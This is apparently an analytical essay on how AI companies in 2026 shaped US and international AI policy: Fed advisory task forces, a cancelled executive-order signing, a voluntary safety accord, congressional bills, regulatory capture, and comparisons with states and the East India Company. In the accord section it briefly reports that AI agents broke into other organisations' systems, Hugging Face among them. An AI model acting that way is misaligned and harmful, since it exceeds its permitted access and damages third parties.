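Warsh has complained that official statistics rely on old survey methods and arrive too late. When he announced the task forces, he said that most chief executives run their businesses on real-time information (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026). He wants the Fed to learn from private data as well.

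AI companies have data that no government agency can collect alone. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published an Economic Index, which sorts a sample of Claude conversations by the kind of work people are doing. The index can show accountants' tasks moving to AI months before a survey would, but not whether an accountant lost a job or finished work early. It covers only one company's users, and Anthropic decides what to publish and could stop at any time.

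Such figures reach central bankers partly through academic research. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, for example, combined payroll records with Anthropic's index to distinguish jobs that AI automates from jobs where it assists people. Central bankers also quote company figures more directly. At Jackson Hole, Warsh cited reports that the two leading labs, presumably OpenAI and Anthropic, were selling more than $100 billion of AI use a year, over six times as much as a year before. Neither company was publicly traded at the time, so outsiders could do little to check the number.

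The Fed has public sources of data on AI use, but they have gaps. The Census Bureau asks businesses about their use of AI every two weeks, and the St. Louis Fed has estimated how many working hours involve it. Cecchetti's commentary noted that nobody can yet link a company's use of AI to its prices, output and number of employees. The Fed could ask for data that make this link without giving any AI company a say in the results.

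### How the advisers' claims compare with other evidence

Jones thinks a productivity boom is under way, according to Axios. American output per hour has grown faster since 2023, and Goolsbee has argued that the increase looked related to technology. But the improvement began before the surge in AI investment, so Money and Banking concluded that the new data centers and chips came too late to have caused it. By early 2026, AI-related investment was adding about one percentage point to economic growth, mostly through the spending itself. A boom could still come later, because companies often need years to reorganise around a new technology.

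The evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Gimbel and her co-authors found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable. In September, Fed governor Michael Barr said that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labor market but that governments and businesses should prepare for one, according to Campbell's *Barr* (2026). His view is compatible with both studies, since people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce. It fits less well with Altman's prediction, though Altman gave no date for it.

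### The case for and against these advisers

The advisers know things the Fed's staff do not. Jones works at a company that can see what its next model does, Sharma manages people whose work AI is changing, and Andreessen hears from start-ups before they have published results. Warsh told senators in July that the Fed had handed the three "a bunch of thinking" but not its decisions, according to FedScoop's *Fed won't outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* (2026).

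At the same hearing, Senator Tina Smith asked why workers should trust a group led largely by people who are likely to get richer from AI. Six senators raised the issue again in August in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026). They pointed out that all three leaders have financial ties to the industry and asked Warsh to add people who have none and who represent workers. Warsh had defended his choices by saying he wanted experts who would disagree, in a kind of "family fight".

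The leaders seem to disagree, since Andreessen expects growth to disappoint and Jones expects a boom. Andreessen's forecast also weakens the simplest charge against him, that an AI investor will exaggerate what AI can do. But the forecast could still serve his interests. If regulation holds the economy back, the remedy is to remove it, which would open health care and education to companies like those he funds. And if AI won't destroy many jobs, Congress has less reason to tax it or slow it down. He may be right, but a labor economist or a union official would be more likely to ask what happens if he is wrong.

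Inside knowledge of AI is also of limited help. In a survey of economists by Karger and colleagues, which Cecchetti's commentary discusses, disagreement about how capable AI will become explained almost none of the variation in growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about what a given level of capability would do to the economy explained about 16%, roughly 50 times as much. People from AI companies know most about capability, which matters less to these forecasts. They have useful data on the economic effects but no special authority. Jones, the one who could not speak in San Francisco, is an exception because he has studied growth for decades.

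### Which conflict-of-interest rules apply

The Federal Reserve bars people with access to confidential interest-rate information from certain investments, makes them hold others for a minimum period and stops them from trading around its meetings. Warsh is also subject to a criminal law on conflicts of interest. In an April letter released by the Office of Government Ethics (2026), he promised to stay out of any "particular matter" that would affect his own finances.

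It is much less clear which ethics rules, if any, apply to the task force's leaders. The trading policy covers Fed policymakers and staff, and neither the Fed's July announcement nor its task-force web pages mention any ethics rules for the outside leaders. The criminal law can cover temporary advisers if an agency formally appoints them as special government employees, but the Fed has not announced any such appointments. Even if they were appointed this way, the law would probably have little effect, because a "particular matter" normally concerns specific companies or a narrow group of them, and advice about the whole economy is broader.

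Another law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, requires most federal advisory committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints and hold public meetings, but it exempts the Federal Reserve. Warsh could therefore legally choose three people from the same industry, and the senators could only ask him to reconsider.

The gap matters most for confidential information. Warsh said in June that some of the Fed's best staff would work with the task forces so that the task force leaders would know what the central bank thinks. An investor could profit from learning early that the Fed's economists had become more worried about AI shares. There is no evidence that any of the leaders has received or used such information. The Fed could still remove much of the doubt by publishing the leaders' AI holdings and holding the leaders to its own trading limits until they report.

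## Does access to leaders change policy?

Research on other industries suggests that companies profit from access to leaders, though the reasons are less clear. In *All the President's Friends* (2020), the economists Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang matched White House visitor records from 2009 to 2015 with the names of executives at about 1,500 large listed American companies and found more than 2,000 meetings. The company's shares gained on average about 0.9% more than market movements would predict, or $900 million for a company worth $100 billion, from ten trading days before a meeting to forty days after it.

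A rise in the share price doesn't prove that a meeting changed anything, because executives may visit when good news is already on its way. Brown and Huang also looked at Trump's unexpected victory in 2016, which made contacts in the Obama administration nearly worthless overnight. Over the next three days, shares in companies with access to Obama's officials did about 0.8% worse than shares in similar companies without it. The executives' meetings didn't cause the election result, so this is better evidence that investors value access. But investors can be wrong, and we can't tell from share prices whether access changed any government decision. The method is also of little use for OpenAI and Anthropic, since neither had listed shares before November 2026.

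The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donations lead to access in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). An activist group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The requests described them, at random, as either constituents or donors. Of the 127 offices told they were constituents, 3 (2.4%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 8 of the 64 offices told they were donors (12.5%). The requests were otherwise the same, so the mention of donations is the likely cause of the difference, although only eleven offices offered such meetings. The experiment did not measure whether any donor changed a vote.

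For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how AI companies influence it. Fifteen brought up agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research. The interviews are good evidence of how experts think this influence works, but not good evidence that it worked in any particular case.

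The most practical way to judge whether access changed a single decision is to compare what executives asked for with what they got and with what officials already wanted. This is harder when AI companies disagree, because if some executives want an order signed and others want it dropped, one group will seem to have won whatever the president does.

### From a 90-day review to a 30-day one

On May 20, 2026, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), officials called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

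Most of the seven-page draft directed the government to protect its own computers. The disputed part concerned "covered frontier models", those with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could ask officials whether a model in development qualified, then give them access to it for up to 90 days before release. Taking part was voluntary even in the draft, which also ruled out compulsory licensing.

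Zuckerberg, Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, all spoke to the president between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sources told Semafor that the three had persuaded the White House to stop the order. Politico's account focused on Sacks, whose opposition surprised officials who had thought he supported the order. The Standard reported that Musk denied responsibility. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the voluntary review, according to Fortune (2026).

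Trump signed a revised order on June 2 without a ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences, both in the section on frontier models.

| Provision | May draft | Order signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a developer releases the model to other partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
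| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Who leads the decision on which models count | National Security Agency | National Security Agency |
| The Commerce Department's part in consultations | Through the head of its standards institute | Through the commerce secretary and the institute |

The cancelled ceremony is unusually good evidence of influence. Officials had finished the text of the order and invited guests, then people from the industry called the president, and he changed his mind within hours. He also repeated one of Sacks's arguments, telling reporters that the order could hinder America's lead over China. Still, a source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", so he may have needed little persuading. The accounts also depend on anonymous sources, who may exaggerate or play down their own side's part.

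The callers' influence over the final order is harder to determine. Some in the industry had pushed for a 14-day limit, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), so 30 days looks like a compromise. But the government had its own reason to shorten the review. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have about six models to examine at any one time if each review took the full 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

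The shorter limit may also delay public releases by more than 30 days. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), counts the 30 days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of important infrastructure. It sets no limit on how long these partners can have early access before the public release.

Politico called the shorter review "the AI industry's latest victory", as Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) noted. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a battle over timing but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document. Cooksey's reading is more accurate, because the callers got a 12-day delay and a shorter review but did not get rid of the review itself, the government's part in choosing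 trusted partners, or the classified tests that determine which models count.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the order signed. Those officials got most of what they had planned, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. Just before the planned ceremony, more than 60 conservative figures, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, had asked for compulsory testing, but they did not get it. Safety advocates still welcomed the change of tone. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation told NOTUS, in *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access to Advanced AI*, that the White House had until recently rejected AI safety as a concern altogether. Anthropic's Mythos model, which had alarmed intelligence officials and bankers in April, probably did more to change that tone than any meeting.

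Trump's order of June 2 gave agencies 60 days to design the review, so it was not ready when the government issued its export-control order against Anthropic ten days after the signing. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process the government would deal with AI case by case and overreact in a crisis. They were not neutral, because Frazier had helped to propose a similar review, but they were right about how the government would behave.

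### A private dinner and a voluntary accord

In September 2026, Amodei called on leading AI companies to slow down. Altman and Musk also wanted to let safety measures catch up, according to *'We can't stifle it': Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police'* (Kinnard, 2026). Only four months earlier, though, Musk had reportedly helped to stop a voluntary review. The companies had since reported several cases of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

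Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and Zuckerberg played down the danger. Zuckerberg argued that every lab already has the "responsibility and incentive" to go only as fast as it safely can. Both also had commercial reasons to oppose a slowdown. Nvidia sells the chips companies use for training, and Meta was trying to catch up with the leading labs. Amodei's company was one of those labs, and a slowdown that applied to everybody might help it stay ahead.

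Trump had taken a position on AI before he met any of the executives. In mid-September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and the following week he told the United Nations that the United States rejected global regulation of AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was to co-host a lunch for the executives, had already called on the companies to "self-regulate" and ruled out a moratorium because it would help China, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026).

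On Sunday, September 27, two days after Anthropic lost in court to the Pentagon, Trump dined privately with Amodei. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) noted that Amodei had been calling for safeguards that the president rejected. It would be hard to get better access than this, but Trump's public position did not change. On Tuesday, before the lunch, he promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI.

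The guest list for the lunch had 31 names, according to *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump sat between Huang and Musk. A chief executive who was there said afterwards that Amodei brought up safety during the talks. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, instead of Altman. Altman told CNBC the same day that OpenAI was "pacing our progress". The company had halted the rollout of a new model the day before because of safety concerns.

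After the lunch, Trump published a two-page accord called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". He had signed it along with Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks that companies training frontier models should set up:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
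2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

These checks could do some good. A board committee that has received an auditor's written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance if someone sues. Companies can also start at once, whereas a law takes months or years. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord left room for innovation, including in safety, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

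The outside audit is weaker than it sounds. The auditor has to judge whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), but the company decides what it intends. If it designs a weak test and runs it properly, an auditor can truthfully report that everything is in order. In June, Cofone (2026) had complained in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems, and the accord continues this practice. None of the four layers gives the government the auditor's findings or requires a company to delay a model that fails.

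The independence of the board committee will also vary by company. Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of Meta's votes, can replace directors whose conclusions he dislikes. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported on the day of the lunch that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. If so, people inside the company had seen the problem but had no one with the power to make executives act. An independent committee could have that power, but it would help only if its members were willing to overrule the chief executive.

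Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no penalties. He told reporters he was considering a board of about ten people to watch over AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Like the voluntary commitments of 2023, the accord depends on companies keeping their word, and some of its steps are things they were already doing or had already promised.

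### Who shaped the accord

Zuckerberg had more say over the accord than anyone else at the lunch, if the press accounts are right. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said he began thinking about it at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on September 24. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner and then drafted the text. Zuckerberg, however, told reporters that the leaders had drafted the principles together.

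Zuckerberg probably influenced the form of the agreement, such as the auditors and the board committees, much more than its direction. He opposed a slowdown and talked to the president at dinner, and five days later the president signed a text that didn't include one. The timing makes it look as if access clearly turned into influence, but Trump and Johnson had wanted self-regulation before Xi arrived in Washington. Without Zuckerberg, the lunch might have ended with a vaguer promise or none, but there is little reason to think it would have ended with binding rules.

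Amodei's influence is less obvious. He asked for slower development and got an agreement that lets each company go at its own speed. Yet his warnings, together with the break-ins, helped make AI safety the subject of a White House lunch held by Trump, who had just called the fear of AI a hoax. The experts Wei interviewed would recognise this as agenda-setting, but getting a problem discussed does not decide what is done about it. Trump also had political reasons to call the executives in, and might have done so even if Amodei had stayed silent. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

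Microsoft and Amazon took part in the lunch but did not sign the accord, so it leaves out two of the companies that supply frontier labs with computing capacity. They seem to have faced no immediate consequences for refusing, as expected with an agreement that carries no penalties.

The accord did not settle the argument over regulation. Within two months Amodei was asking Congress to make outside testing compulsory, which suggests he did not think signing the accord was enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in November, so the pace of releases did not visibly slow. Outsiders have a much harder time judging whether the companies' internal checks improved, because they have no auditors' reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) had warned shortly before the lunch that treating voluntary rules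 as permanent could lead to a decade of promises with no enforceable accountability. The accord's sentence about future laws could help to avoid this, but Congress could have passed such laws without it.

### Amodei's plan and three proposals in Congress

In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out what he wanted from legislation. Frontier labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside their offices. The government would be able to block a training run it considered too risky. A lab with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using that model to help build the next one. Amodei did not ask for a general pause.

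The waiting period addresses a danger that a review before release can miss. A model that speeds up its maker's own research can help produce a more capable successor before customers get the first one. The pause would give people time to study the new model before it affects the design of another. It would last about as long as the review that parts of the industry resisted in May, but this time the law would require it.

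By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Put forward by | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
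| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability when models harm third parties through unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is closest to Amodei's plan, since it would put evaluators inside the labs and could slow the growth of capabilities. The similar wording is weak evidence that he influenced it, because some lawmakers had wanted compulsory testing well before November. When Trump signed his order in June, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said he "would go farther" and pointed to a bill he had written with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Their bill would require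 developers to join an evaluation programme at the Energy Department. Amodei may have given an existing idea more publicity and made it easier for cautious members of Congress to support.

None of the three proposals had become law by December 4. Any that did not pass before the Congress ended in early January 2027 would lapse and have to be reintroduced. Johnson, who as Speaker largely controls which bills reach a vote in the House, said after the September lunch that a consensus on AI legislation had been "elusive". Trump could veto any bill that did pass.

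Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, it might take effect too late for Amodei's own timetable. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it were signed in January 2027, they would start in the summer of 2028. At Évian, Amodei reportedly estimated that models would outperform people at everything within a year or two, and that period would be over by then.

Amodei had dined with the president, attended the lunch and signed the accord. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all backed his call for a slower pace in September. Yet he had not obtained a binding law or the White House's backing for one. The callers in May had a far easier task because they only had to persuade one man not to sign something that afternoon. A new law needs majorities in both houses and normally the president's signature, so its opponents have many more chances to stop it. Access to a president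 is therefore probably worth more to executives who want to prevent a rule than to those who want to create one.

### Are calls for regulation a form of capture?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture means that policy serves the regulated industry instead of the public. In a classic 1971 argument, the economist George Stigler said that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. He gave the example of American trucking, where limits on who could carry goods protected the railways and the truckers who already had permits.

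Rules can protect big companies even when they apply to everybody. In a hypothetical case where audits and tests cost each AI developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. The big company would gladly pay if it expected the start-up to give up. Established labs also have more former colleagues to place in a new regulator and more experts to advise it on writing the tests.

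Amodei's defenders can reply that the proposed duties would fall on the companies asking for them, and that companies seeking protection do not usually ask for such burdens. His plan targets frontier labs. A start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model would not train anything the government might want to block, while Anthropic would have evaluators in its offices and might have to abandon a training run after spending a great deal of money on it.

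The waiting period could hurt the leading company more than its rivals, depending on how Congress wrote it. Suppose one lab is four months ahead of another. If only the leader's model is strong enough to trigger a three-month wait, the other lab can keep working and cut the gap to one month. If both have to wait three months when they reach the same level, the gap stays at four. The second version would suit the leader, because it would have more time to earn money from its existing models without losing any of its lead.

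A company can therefore benefit overall from a rule that burdens it, so Sacks's charge cannot be dismissed just because Anthropic would have to obey the law too. But this proves less than he suggests, because a rule can be good for both the public and Anthropic, as a food safety law can be good for both diners and careful restaurants. To show capture, Sacks would need to point to something in the plan that helps the leading labs without making AI safer, such as a requirement that covered small developers of harmless models or a board of lab employees that decided which tests to use.

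The experts in Wei's study mostly worried about a different kind of capture, in which companies' influence leads to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favour some goals over others. The events of May and September fit that description at least as well as Amodei's plan does. In May, Sacks, a venture capitalist, helped to stop an order after private conversations with the president. In September, the head of a company reportedly drafted the standards his own company would follow. Neither episode proves capture, because Sacks and Zuckerberg may sincerely believe that regulation would cost America its lead or make products worse. But anyone who dismisses Amodei's proposal as self-interested would have to dismiss their objections for the same reason.

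A less flattering explanation of Amodei's plan is that an executive risks little by asking for strict laws Congress is unlikely to pass, and can get credit for responsibility without ever facing an evaluator. OpenAI's record gives some reason for suspicion, since Altman publicly called for licensing in 2023 after his company had privately asked European officials for lighter rules. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of its sincerity if it supported a specific bill while it was being drafted, including the provisions that would burden the company most, such as liability for harm its models cause to third parties. The changes its lobbyists ask congressional staff to make to the SAFE AI Act will be better evidence of what the company wants than anything Amodei publishes.

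## Should AI companies be treated like states?

Axios wrote after the Évian lunch that AI companies "are now the equivalent of nation-states". People who say this may be making a factual claim that the companies now act like states, or they may mean that heads of government should receive them like states, by including them in talks and having them sign the agreement.

The second claim does not follow from the first. Governments negotiate with militias that hold territory without accepting that a militia speaks for the people who live there. Conversely, more than 100 states keep diplomatic relations with the Sovereign Order of Malta, a Catholic charitable order that lost its island to Napoleon in 1798 and governs no country today. Leaders can meet whomever they like, whether or not that person represents a state.

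### The legal test

The usual legal definition of a state comes from the Montevideo Convention, a 1933 treaty between countries in the Americas. Under it, a state has a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Most people would also expect a state to collect taxes, make law and use force.

| Feature of a state | Nearest thing a frontier AI company has | Where it falls short |
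|---|---|---|
| Permanent population | Up to hundreds of millions of users | They are citizens of somewhere else and can close their accounts |
| Defined territory | Data centers | Another state's law applies to the land |
| Government | Executives and a board | Courts and regulators can overrule them |
| Relations with other states | Memoranda with ministries | These are promises or contracts, not treaties |
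| Taxation | Subscription fees | Customers can refuse to pay |
| Lawmaking | Rules on how people may use a model | State law takes priority |
| Force | Closing accounts, withdrawing a model | No police, prisons or army |

AI companies most resemble states in foreign relations, since Britain's memoranda with them look rather like diplomacy. The International Court of Justice considered a similar question in 1952, when Britain argued that an oil concession Iran had given to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also an agreement between the two governments. The court disagreed and called it "nothing more than a concessionary contract" with a foreign company.

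Of the differences between states and AI companies, the ability to use force is the most likely to change. A company with the world's best model for breaking into computers has something close to a weapon, which it could use without an army. But using it on somebody else's network without permission would be a crime, and the police could arrest the company's staff.

Comparisons of size can also mislead. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won’t Run the World* mentions the common claim that many corporations are "colossal" next to smaller countries. People often support this claim by comparing a company's market value with a country's annual output. But market value is what investors would pay for all the profits they ever expect, while output covers a single year. Comparing yearly income is fairer. The US federal government takes in more than $5 trillion a year, about a hundred times OpenAI's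 annualized revenue. OpenAI takes in many times more than the government of Barbados but, unlike that government, can't pass laws.

### Why companies have power without being states

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) how a company can be powerful without an army. In a market economy, business people decide what to produce, where to build and how many workers to hire. These decisions affect the public as much as most laws do. A government can forbid some of them, but it normally can't order a company to invest, so it has to offer incentives. Officials who want to be re-elected therefore consider what business needs even without being lobbied. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business and concluded that the large corporation "fits oddly into democratic theory and vision".

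Lindblom's argument fits well with the years after 2024, when presidents and ministers offered permits and publicity to anyone who promised data centers. It does less to explain why the Treasury summoned bank chiefs over Mythos, because they were alarmed by what the model could do, not by a threat to withhold investment. David Vogel, another political scientist, objected in 1987 that corporate power rises and falls, and that American business had lost many fights over pollution and consumer safety around 1970. Lindblom was also writing about business in general. A single company has less leverage, because if OpenAI refuses to build in Ohio, Google might build there instead.

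In *Rival States, Rival Firms* (1991), the business scholar John Stopford and the political economist Susan Strange argued that governments had come to compete for shares of world markets more than for territory, and needed companies' technology and capital to do it. Diplomacy had therefore become triangular: governments bargained with each other and with companies, and companies bargained with each other. The AI campus in Abu Dhabi involves all three kinds of bargaining, and the bargaining between governments decided when the chips arrived. In Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia, Stopford and Strange found that bargaining strength varied with the country and the industry. Theirs is probably the most useful account of AI companies, because it explains, without treating Anthropic as a state, why the company could refuse the Pentagon in February but had to obey the Commerce Department in June.

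Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, went much further in his 2021 essay *The Technopolar Moment*. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, he explained that he had never seen oil companies or banks as geopolitical actors in their own right, because they exist in physical space, where states can regulate them. He thought technology companies were different because they had built the digital space they work in and "actually have sovereignty over" it, according to the Star Tribune's *Big Tech is a growing geopolitical force*. His leading example was Facebook and Twitter's suspension of President Trump's accounts in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, which no court or agency had told them to do.

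That November, Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order*. He argued that states keep the decisive powers because they make and enforce the law, command armed forces and have the loyalty of their citizens.

Events since then have mostly supported Walt's view, at least for large states. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's owner, agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension. It might have won in court, but evidently preferred good relations with the new president. In June 2026 a single American order led Anthropic to take two models offline for customers everywhere. The chips, cables and employees that digital space depends on are all in some country and subject to its laws.

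Bremmer's description is closer to the truth for a small country, which can neither inspect a frontier model nor stop its withdrawal. But such a country faces the American government as well as the company. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* quotes Bremmer as saying that the companies "face constraints on their power to act". He also thought states might win. One of the three futures he sketched in 2021, according to GZERO Media's *Why governments vs big tech is the wrong question*, was a technology cold war in which governments took back control of a divided internet. 2026 looks more like that future than like the two in which companies prevail, since Washington is restricting who can use American models and Beijing is reviewing the sale of start-ups to foreigners.

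### A company that did govern

The East India Company is an example of a company with the powers of a state. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it on the last day of 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters let it make war and peace, mint coins and hold trials. In 1764 it helped defeat the Mughal emperor's forces, and the next year he granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. By the early 1800s it had about 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India.

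The East India Company would have met most of the Montevideo criteria for statehood, but it was not independent. Parliament set up a board to supervise it in 1784, opened Indian trade to competitors in 1813 and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858.

Some of this resembles the position of AI companies. The East India Company could do things in Asia that the English state could not, and it became so important that Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 to keep it going. Its shareholders in London also gained or lost from decisions about people who had no say in them. When famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the company kept collecting taxes while people starved, and millions probably died.

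The similarity between AI companies and the East India Company does not extend to the source of their power. The Crown gave the East India Company the right to wage war and to keep competitors out, and no government has given an AI company either right. OpenAI and Anthropic hold their position because they are good at building AI models, which is difficult, and they could lose it within months if they stopped training new ones.

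The charter also gave Parliament leverage over the company that Congress lacks over AI companies. From 1793 the charter came up for renewal every 20 years, and each time members of Parliament could investigate the company and change the terms. Anthropic and OpenAI are ordinary Delaware corporations whose registration doesn't expire, so Congress has to pass a new law before it can require anything of them. A licence to train frontier models that expired every few years would give Congress similar leverage.

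### Companies and governments on one list

On November 9, 2026, Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 people, many by video, and published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first lists the leaders of six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It then lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, followed by four civil society organisations.

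The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Two weeks after the meeting, Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. The wording also varies slightly. "Verification" is among the urgent priorities in the Dutch copy and in the version from Macron's office, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian one. A treaty would have an agreed text, and many of these governments would have needed their parliaments to approve it.

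The declaration gives AI developers and governments different duties, although its single list of signatures suggests that a chief executive and a prime minister are equals. Developers commit to disclosing what their models can do and the risks they know about, and to having a way to shut down any model under their control, even during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and "recognize the need" for clear law on who is responsible for large-scale damage. The declaration also calls for strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. On paper, this keeps governments in charge, but companies have no standards to comply with until the authorities set or recognise some.

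The declaration's weakest promise concerns outside testing. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds a second qualifier, "as appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

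Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a declaration with foreign governments that their own government did not join. This is probably the most state-like part of the episode, because a company that chooses its own commitments abroad has the beginnings of a foreign policy. But the declaration has no legal force, and an American order could override it the same day.

It makes sense to ask companies for their signatures because only OpenAI, not Macron, can promise to shut down an OpenAI training run. But a company doesn't need the standing of a government to make promises about its own conduct. Governments meet as equals because each represents a population that can't easily leave. If companies had the same standing, an American who owned Microsoft shares would have two representatives at the meeting, while a Barbadian with no shares would have one at most. Companies that attend should therefore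 speak for themselves, answer questions and sign for what they control, and leave decisions on the public's behalf to governments.

In 2017 Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry, with an office in Silicon Valley. This lets Denmark take technology companies seriously without confusing them with states. The ambassador can find out what companies plan and tell them what Denmark wants, but the companies get no vote on anything.

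### Should governments and companies decide together?

Somebody still has to decide which models companies may train, release and withdraw. Supporters of partnership want governments and companies to decide jointly. Their best argument is that a company knows its model and can change it within hours, while a government can compel the companies that won't cooperate. The Paris Call takes this view, stating that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks".

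The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, is a precedent for giving companies and civil society more than a symbolic role in writing AI standards. Each member country has two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers. The delegates vote separately on labour standards, but a convention binds a country only if its government ratifies it.

But a partnership between only governments and AI companies lacks a third party like the workers at the Labour Organization, who want different things from employers and can say so. An AI company mostly faces governments that also want its data centers. If the company can walk out, it effectively has a veto, and the public may never learn what it was given to stay. Altman himself warned the leaders at Évian not to cede their responsibilities to labs like his, which is an argument against letting a partnership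 go that far.

### Should elected governments have the last word?

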